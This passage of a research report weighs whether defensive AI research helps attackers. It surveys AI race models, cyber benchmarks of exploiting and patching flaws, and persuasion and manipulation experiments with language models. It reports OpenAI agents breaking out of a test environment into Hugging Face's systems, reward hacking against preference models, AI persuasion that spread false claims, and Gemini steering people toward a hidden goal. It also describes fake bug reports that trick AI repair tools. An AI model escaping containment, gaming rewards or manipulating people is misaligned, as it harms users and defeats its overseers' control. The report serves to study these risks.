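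Hoffman assumed that machine learning defences would work well enough for major powers to rely on them, and that their flaws would persist. If research made detectors impossible to fool, defenders would no longer need to break in, but attackers would have even more reason to sabotage a detector during its development. If the flaws were so bad that attackers could always get past a finished detector, they would have no new reason to break in early.

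Hoffman acknowledged that real cyber operations had rarely provoked a forceful response. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) discusses the idea that cyber operations act as a "pressure release valve", letting states retaliate or gain influence without conventional force. Slow preparation may also limit escalation, because a state that needs months to craft an attack can't retaliate within hours.

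### A race between two teams

Rivals can also endanger each other and everyone else by rushing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

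A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 that know each other's strength, with enmity at 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.4. The second team can then choose 0.09 and win with a score of 0.41. It would have only a 9% chance of avoiding a disaster, but it takes the risk because losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.5. The second team can't beat that even with no precautions. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

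The general formula follows from the second team's choice. Let Δ be the leader's lead. The second team overtakes a leader with safety s by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is also about what winning is then worth to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

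Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which teams do not know even that. The last case is plausible if nobody knows how hard the technology is to build. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and a larger μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

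| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues say in summary that more knowledge brings more danger. The table supports this for the step from complete ignorance to any knowledge. Learning about a rival has a less consistent effect, and at an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1 it reduces the danger from 56% to 42%.

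These differences arise because what teams know affects which of them take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is likely to have cut corners only when all the teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has less reason to cut corners, because it is as likely to be ahead as behind and may spoil a project that would have won anyway.

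### When information makes a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, which suits a technology whose path is well understood. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They studied two states that develop a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

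e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the enmity. The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and American spending rose sharply.

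Emery-Xu and colleagues reached three results about information:

- A race in which states do not know their own capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own.
- If decisiveness is low or moderate, a race in which both states know both capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and a close rival gives them little reason to cut corners because doing so gains them little.
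- If decisiveness and enmity are both high, public knowledge can be more dangerous, because states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the order changes at a decisiveness of about 6.

Even in a perfectly decisive race, public knowledge is the more dangerous case only if capabilities vary widely enough. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues imply that μ, which measures this variation, must be above 1 when enmity is 1 and above about 1.67 when enmity is 0.5.

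Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and secret or public capabilities. They cite the American fear of a missile gap in the 1950s as a case of secrecy hiding a wide gap. They cite South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own, as a case of secrecy preventing a race. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

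### Protections that make disasters cheaper

Defences can affect these races too. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states take at least as much care, and often more, when a disaster would harm them more. Defensive research that limits this harm may therefore lead states to take less care. This is the formal version of risk compensation, which Hendrycks and colleagues worried about with forecasting tools.

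A small extension of the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that protections raise the value of a disaster from 0 to d for both teams. The second team's choice then leads to a safety level of (1 − d)Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 without protections, so the chance of disaster is 20% and the expected loss is 20% of the full damage. If protections halve the damage (d = 0.5), safety falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster rises to 60%, and the expected loss rises to 30%.

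The same protections help in a closer race. With a lead of 0.2, they lower safety from 0.4 to 0.2, but they also lower the expected loss from 60% to 40%. In this extension, halving the damage raises the expected loss if the leader's safety was initially between two thirds and 1, and reduces it if safety was lower. The example assumes that both teams know about the protections and take full account of them, which makes the effect as strong as it can be.

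### Races in which rivals can slow down

In the models so far, each side chooses its safety level once, but real companies and governments can watch each other and change course. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and heads of other American AI companies supported him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

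In this model, each firm can set its speed anywhere between 0 and 1 at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. When the more advanced firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk grows as that firm gets further past it. If both firms race at full speed, each firm's profits grow at a rate α − β, where α is the gain from its own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. If both keep level with the threshold, each firm's profits grow at only g(α − β).

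From the threshold, racing together is therefore worse for both firms than pacing together once the yearly risk of disaster, suitably averaged, exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β)

As an invented example, suppose profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half their top speed. If they slow down to match safety, profits grow by 2% a year, so both do better by slowing down when racing carries a disaster risk of more than 2% a year.

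The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm that can hide its internal progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes slowing down harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) contains a similar result for firms that can't observe each other well. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does, and they end up waiting for each other to stop.

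This gives a much better case for monitoring tools than the table from Armstrong and colleagues does. A team that chooses only once can use knowledge of a rival's progress to judge how many corners it must cut to win. When firms can respond to each other over time, that knowledge also lets a firm slow down without fearing that its rival is secretly pulling ahead.

Formal models also differ on whether a forecast of disaster would make anyone more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk favours slowing down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player loses the same amount in a catastrophe, and that loss cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, so its size does not affect the race. The answer depends on whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. A leading company that pauses may lower the risk for everyone, but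 a government that expects its rival to deploy the same system next month has less reason to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### What a forecasting tool would have to change

None of these models includes a forecasting tool. A forecast could affect a race only by changing what decision-makers believe about at least one of the quantities in the models.

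| Belief | The race gets more dangerous if | The race gets safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the rivals | a rival turns out to be closer than leaders thought | a feared rival turns out to be far behind |
| Decisiveness | progress looks predictable, so small leads seem to settle the race | progress looks uncertain |
| Risk of disaster | the risk looks lower | the risk looks higher, and leaders think that their own restraint would reduce it |
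| A rival's conduct during a slowdown | leaders wrongly conclude that the rival has sped up | leaders can quickly see that the rival is holding back |

Correcting a mistaken belief about the gap can have a large effect. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity at 1, suppose a team leads by 0.6 but believes it leads by only 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.1 and wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. With an accurate forecast, it could raise its safety level to 0.6 and cut that chance to 40%.

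Now suppose that the team leads by 0.1 but believes it leads by 0.6. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a rival who knows the true gap overtakes it with a level just below 0.5, so the chance of disaster is about 50%. An accurate forecast would make the leader cut its safety level to 0.1, raising the chance of disaster to 90%. Accuracy raises the risk here because the leader underestimates its rival, whereas it greatly lowered the risk in the first case, where the leader overestimated its rival. Whether accurate forecasts help on average therefore depends partly on which mistake leaders make more often.

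Learning that the gap between rivals is wide may not make a race safer if the rivals are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, a state that lags behind holds back until it catches up, provided that hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high, since a state that is behind may then gamble out of desperation.

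The effect of a forecast also depends on who sees it. In the public-information case that Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues model, both sides know both capabilities. A forecasting tool held by one government would inform only that side, a case neither model covers. Publishing the forecast would bring the situation closer to the public-information case, and could also help leaders to negotiate. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A credible public estimate of the gap in capability might show both sides what such a pact is worth.

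A published forecast has little effect unless leaders believe it and would not have learned the same thing from spies or published test results. Its effect is larger when rivals are secretive, because leaders then have fewer other ways to learn about them. Experiments with AI advisers can show whether people change their decisions after reading a forecast, but not whether the new decisions make a race safer.

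The two models also treat each side's capability as given, so they cannot represent a government doubling its budget or a new company joining because a forecast made the prize look close. New competitors alone could add a lot of risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public information, with enmity and the range of capability both set to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

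Many forecasts, such as those that help a health ministry plan hospital beds, would leave all these beliefs unchanged and give nobody a reason to race. The danger is greatest for forecasts of when a powerful technology will arrive and of who will build it first. These can make progress look more predictable, so the race seems more decisive, and can also show rivals that they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that disclosure is safest early in a technology's development, when decisiveness is low. In 2023 they treated talk of imminent human-level AI as media hype, because experts thought it was decades away, and warned that hype could make a race more dangerous. If AI progress has become more predictable since then, their model implies that publishing who is ahead has become riskier. Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race or the enmity between its participants, so the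 model cannot show which side of the dividing line the race is on.

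## Controlled tests of finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws

Researchers can measure how well an AI system finds, exploits and fixes software flaws much more directly than they can measure a race. They mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a program scores automatically. A benchmark that tests one model on both attack and repair can help show whether a model can be good at fixing flaws without being good at exploiting them. If developers could build such a model, they could give it to everyone without helping attackers much.

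Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and proving that it is real, usually with an input that makes the program crash. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker writes an exploit that turns the crash into a way to achieve the attacker's goal, such as controlling the machine.

### A competition that scored only defence

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, the teams' programs had attacked each other's software, but the new contest dropped the attacks. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

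The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that no AI model could have seen the answers in its training data. A patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Late answers earned less, and teams lost points for wrong ones.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA at first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 22 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024).

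DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits, the company that came second, says in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* that this is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 43 planted and 11 real flaws, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw. That figure is higher partly because the seven teams often did the same work.

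*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* is a later analysis of the final, written partly by researchers at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The researchers counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched. They also ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds random inputs to software until something crashes, and in ideal conditions it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, and the researchers credit language models for most of that gain. Attackers could already have found about half of the planted flaws with free tools, so AI contributed mainly to the rest.

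Fifteen of those 22 flaws came from tasks in which the systems examined a recent change to a program. Reading a published fix takes the same skill, so better systems could also raise w, the chance that attackers turn a fix into an attack.

The researchers ran their own tests, giving two simple patch-writing agents a proof of each flaw and asking for a fix. One agent, Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them (38%). Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program draw the wrong colours. The model fees for both agents came to about $340, while the reviewers needed two person-weeks to check the results. Among the finalists, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%.

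DARPA scored only defence, but the finalists' systems can also help attackers. DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their code, so attackers can directly reuse the half of each system that finds flaws. The contest probably added little to general AI ability, because the teams built software around models that companies had already trained, and only one team used a model that it had fine-tuned itself. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's view that cyberdefence is mostly engineering.

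### Attack and repair scores for the same flaws

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested how well AI agents, models that can run commands and act on the results, could attack and repair software. They used 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Companies had paid the people who found these flaws between $10 and $30,485. One flaw let a customer delete another customer's project because the program did not check who owned it. The researchers set three tasks for each flaw: find a flaw with no hints, exploit a flaw that the researchers described, or patch the described flaw. Agents had up to three attempts.

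| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five custom agents with various models | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

The commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, patched far more flaws than they exploited, while the custom agents did about equally well at both. Much of this difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to files and commands. When run in Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched 87.5% of the flaws. In the custom harness, a version of the same model patched at most 60% but exploited 67.5%, the highest exploit score of any agent. A developer can make an agent more defensive without changing the model, but an attacker can undo this by changing the harness.

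The patch test is also easier to pass than it looks, because a patch passed if the program still worked and one known exploit no longer did. According to *CWE-bench* (2026), a working attack is proof of its own success, whereas a patch that blocks one exploit may leave close variants open or disable the feature. Claude Code also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the AI Cyber Challenge, so the rejected patches there give a rough idea of the error. If 38% of its patches in *BountyBench* were also wrong, its true score would be about 55%, slightly below its exploit score of 57.5%. This is only an illustration because the two tests used different software, but it shows that an apparent lead for defence can disappear once people check the patches.

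Patching also looks easy because the agents did not have to find the flaw. In the task without hints, the best agent succeeded only 12.5% of the time. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find, prove and then fix 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. The typical project had about 613,000 lines of code, and the typical human fix changed seven of them. Agents often succeeded at writing the patch, but finding and proving flaws remained difficult and lowered their overall scores. Attackers and defenders need the steps that agents still struggled with most, so research that improves those steps helps both.

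Another benchmark, *CyberGym* (2025), tests only the steps that attackers and defenders share. It contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 projects. For each one, an agent receives a description of the flaw and the vulnerable code, and must produce an input that triggers it. The agent passes if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) explains that an input that passes may have triggered a different flaw from the one described. This matters less for judging how dangerous the agent is, since an attacker doesn't need a particular flaw, but a defender who patches the wrong one remains exposed.

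Both sets of scores may partly reflect memorisation. Many benchmarks use published flaws, and *CWE-bench* notes that a model may have seen the developer's fix during training. Results also vary widely between tests. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the best scores known early that year, including only 22.3% on one patching benchmark. With scores as far apart as 90% and 22.3%, a single benchmark cannot show the general balance between attack and defence.

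### Government tests of newer models

*BountyBench* tested models from 2025, which later models have far surpassed. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models independently of the companies that build them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) summarises their results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026.

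The British institute used capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows what the model can do to an undefended network.

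The American centre used a test that measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, each its developer's strongest public model at the time. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes its researchers' own use of this test in May 2026. They gave nine models 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, together with the published fixes. Mythos Preview reached the highest level of attack on 18 of the 41. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to reach it, and did so once, only inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

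These results come closest to a laboratory measurement of w. Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the V8 flaws, well above the 0.2 that made flaw hunting harmful in one case of the worked example. But w also depends on whether attackers have such a model and use it. The researchers expected public models to catch up, which would end the head start of defenders with early access.

The tests Mosk cites measure only attack, so they can't show whether Mythos Preview improved as much at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. That comparison would be the most useful for judging the net effect.

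### Where the offensive skill came from

Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. According to Mosk, the company attributes the model's skill at this to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Outsiders can't verify this without seeing how Anthropic trained the model, but other evidence points the same way. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes Cochise, an automated attack tool that Happe and Cito built for research. Its success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with models from late 2025 onwards. Zhuo and colleagues also argue, without measuring it, that attack skill comes mainly from general reasoning and coding ability, so deleting attack examples from the training data would not remove it.

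If they are right, defensive research adds little to what attackers can do with the most capable models. An attacker with access to such a model would have most of the skill even if no security researcher had ever built a benchmark. Defensive research would also deserve less credit for protection, since general progress would produce better patches too. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a higher score may not mean that safety research has achieved anything.

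Defensive research still contributes the harnesses, tools and benchmarks around the models. In *BountyBench* and *ExploitBench*, the same model did better or worse depending on its harness, and in *ExploitBench* the size of this effect differed between models. But a sophisticated harness is not always necessary. A commentary published by IBM describes how the researcher Sean Heelan found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux operating system with OpenAI's o3, using only the model's ordinary programming interface. He ran it a hundred times, for about $116 in total. Withholding specialised tools would not have prevented this discovery, though one success cannot establish how often the method works.

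A published tool may also become more dangerous after its release. Happe and colleagues note that researchers who publish attack tools often say their prototypes are too weak for criminals to use, but this stops being true when someone connects the same tool to a newer model. The rise in Cochise's success rate does not show how much harm the tool itself adds. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the new model's results with and without the tool. Happe and colleagues recommend a similar test, asking developers to try every tool with at least two models to separate the tool's contribution from the model's.

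Benchmarks could provide more uplift than tools do, because models can be trained on the automatic scores. Zhuo and colleagues recommend practice networks for training because an exploit either works or fails, which gives the model clear feedback. Patches are much harder to grade, as the rejected ones from the AI Cyber Challenge show. The same effort on benchmarks may therefore improve attack faster than defence. The uplift would be greatest for smaller models that anyone can download, which lack the skill that stronger models gain from general progress. Happe and colleagues cite research suggesting that small models can already get competitive results in automated attacks.

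Training on such tasks might also produce a capabilities externality, because a model that learns to search large programs, test its guesses and persist through long tasks may become better at ordinary software work. None of the tests described here compared a model's general ability before and after defensive training, a comparison Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022.

### The dispute over teaching AI to hack

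Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build capable attack agents. In their view, software has long been partly protected because skilled attackers are scarce and concentrate on valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of small targets at little extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. Built-in safeguards do not stop attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Defenders therefore need to know in advance which flaws such agents will exploit, and they can learn this only by running similar agents.

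The proposal has three restrictions. Developers would test each version of an attack agent and decide from the results who may use it. The agents would work only in closed practice networks that log everything they do. Developers would then use what the agents found to train separate models that detect and repair flaws, and would release only those models.

The plan depends on containment, but Zhuo and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available" and that even restricted models can leak or be copied. If that is true of ordinary models, it is also true of an agent trained to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The benchmarks also cast doubt on whether the models developers release would be purely defensive, because attack and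 defense both involve detecting flaws.

Zhuo and colleagues discuss several objections, including that criminals may be slow to adopt unreliable AI tools. They reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first, but still paid off when criminals used them on a large scale. They also consider the possibility that AI progress will stall, but think it unwise to count on it. Neither reply shows that building attack agents protects defenders better than spending the same money on fixing flaws faster.

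Happe and colleagues are more worried about what attack tools do once they exist. They argue that older tools had at least some limits. A vulnerability scanner might be dangerous in a power plant, for example, but few people could get inside to use it. With AI agents, nobody can fully predict what the tool will do, how much damage it may cause or who will use it. They conclude that the technology helps attackers more than defenders in the short term, although it may eventually give smaller organisations security tests they could not otherwise afford.

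Happe and colleagues base their conclusion on argument and examples, and it concerns attack agents in general more than the extra effect of defensive research. In one of their examples, automated defence creates a new weakness because attackers can submit false bug reports that trick an AI repair tool into adding a flaw to the program. According to research they cite, such attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automatic filters caught only about 62% of the attacks.

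The two papers recommend more similar precautions than their conclusions suggest. Happe and colleagues accept that good defence requires understanding attackers. They want researchers to make defence the explicit goal, control access to the attack components, and describe possible misuse when they publish. They generally favour open-weight models but would keep models with strong attack skills closed. They also recognise that this can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, Anthropic's model refused to help because of its misuse safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

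The main disagreement is therefore about whether researchers should do more work on attacks or on defences. Zhuo and colleagues believe that AI developers neglect attack research, whereas Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, believes that academic rewards already favour it. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of research on attacks against AI systems themselves, such as images altered to fool a classifier, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences, while several large AI conferences had slightly more defence papers.

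Zhang attributes the difference to the standard of proof. An attack paper needs only one system that fails, but a defence has to withstand every attack a reviewer can think of without making the system much worse at its job. Grading patches poses a similar problem, although his figures don't cover the use of AI to protect ordinary software. The figures also depend on how he sorted the papers. For example, he counted methods for evading facial recognition as attacks, even though many people would use them to protect their privacy. His ratio shows an imbalance in what researchers publish, and he concedes that a young field may need to understand attacks before it can build good defences.

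## Controlled tests of turning a detector into a training signal

Exploits are easy to grade because they either work or fail. Manipulation is harder to grade, but a detector's score provides a rough grade. A manipulator can use that score as a training signal, rewarding a model for low scores to evade the detector or for high scores, which might make its messages more manipulative.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a manipulator uses a manipulation detector to train a model. The evidence comes instead from a toxicity score in drug research, experiments on political persuasion, and tests of whether manipulative tactics work.

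### How choosing by score shifts the average

Suppose a model writes messages whose manipulation scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. If a sender asks the model for four versions of each message and sends only the highest-scoring one, the messages he sends average 0.8, although the model has not changed. If he sends the lowest-scoring version instead, they average 0.2.

| Versions to choose from | Average score if he sends the lowest | Average score if he sends the highest |
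|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A higher score is useful to the sender only if it goes together with something he wants, such as sales. Let σ be the standard deviation of the messages' real effect, which measures how much they differ, and let ρ be the correlation between score and effect, which runs from −1 to 1. If scores and effects both follow bell curves, sending the highest-scoring of n versions raises the average effect by

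ρ × σ × m(n)

where m(n) is about 1.03 for four versions, 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20. With a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, choosing from 12 versions gains about 1.6 points. If the correlation is zero, he gains nothing however many versions he compares, and if it is negative, the highest-scoring messages do worse than average.

The correlation between a score and what it is meant to measure can also break down when a model is trained hard to raise the score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a preference reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the score kept rising during training while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. A manipulator who trained a model hard on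 a detector's score could likewise end up with text that the detector rates as very manipulative but that fools nobody.

### A toxicity score with its sign reversed

*Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* describes the generative adversarial network, a common way to train one program against another. One program produces samples, a second labels each one real or artificial, and the first learns to produce samples that the second labels real.

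The clearest published case of inversion comes from drug research. Urbina and colleagues (2022) had a program that designed possible medicines and used a predicted-toxicity score to avoid harmful ones. They reversed the score so that it rewarded toxicity. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, the program generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new structures that the program predicted would be more toxic.

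The group did not make or test any of the molecules, so the experiment does not show that the new ones are as dangerous as the program predicted, or that someone with such a list could produce or use a weapon. The group published the result as a warning and withheld operational details. The review concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a protective score and how many candidates the search then produces. Neither finding measures how much the search would add to an attacker's capabilities, because an attacker already knows about existing weapons and would still need a laboratory for any new one.

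Messages are much cheaper to produce and test than molecules. A manipulator can send a list of promising messages within minutes, so an inverted detector could be useful to him much sooner. But he may not need one, because he can send messages and see which ones work.

### A reward model for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model on evidence of what persuades people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

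The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a reply would change the person's mind. In later conversations, a language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasion. This applied the selection method from the worked example to real people. The researchers also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

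| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open-source models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open-source models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not statistically reliable) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more consistent replies (a smaller σ in the formula), which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

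The models became less accurate even though nobody had rewarded false claims. The reward model favoured replies with more factual claims, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. To test whether the falsehoods themselves persuaded people, the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a side effect of including more information. A training signal can evidently cause harm that it doesn't measure, and a manipulator would have little reason to correct the errors.

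Much of the gain in persuasion was possible without a reward model. Asking a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. An ordinary update to GPT-4o raised persuasion more than the reward model did for any group of models. A reward model may therefore help someone limited to a small open model a good deal, but add little for someone with access to the newest commercial model.

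### Beating expert persuaders with a prompt

In a second set of experiments, the AI systems were prompted to provide information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of human persuaders in written conversations. The strongest humans were 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

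The AI systems changed people's minds by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

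The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus, some of which they could donate to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. All the participants had volunteered for paid studies, and few people would spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot without payment.

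Neither set of experiments used a detector, and the later systems were very persuasive without one. Participants also had trouble noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up. A detector that checks facts could therefore protect readers from falsehoods they would miss on their own.

### Whether a manipulation score predicts success

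The reward model learned from how far people's opinions moved, whereas a manipulation detector built to protect people scores messages for tactics such as flattery or false urgency. A message full of honest evidence may therefore persuade many people but get a low score from the detector, while a clumsy appeal to guilt may get a high score and persuade nobody. Inverting the detector helps a manipulator only if the tactics it detects also persuade people.

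*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In nine studies at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. A control group read information cards, while everyone else talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers either told the model to use particular manipulative tactics or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

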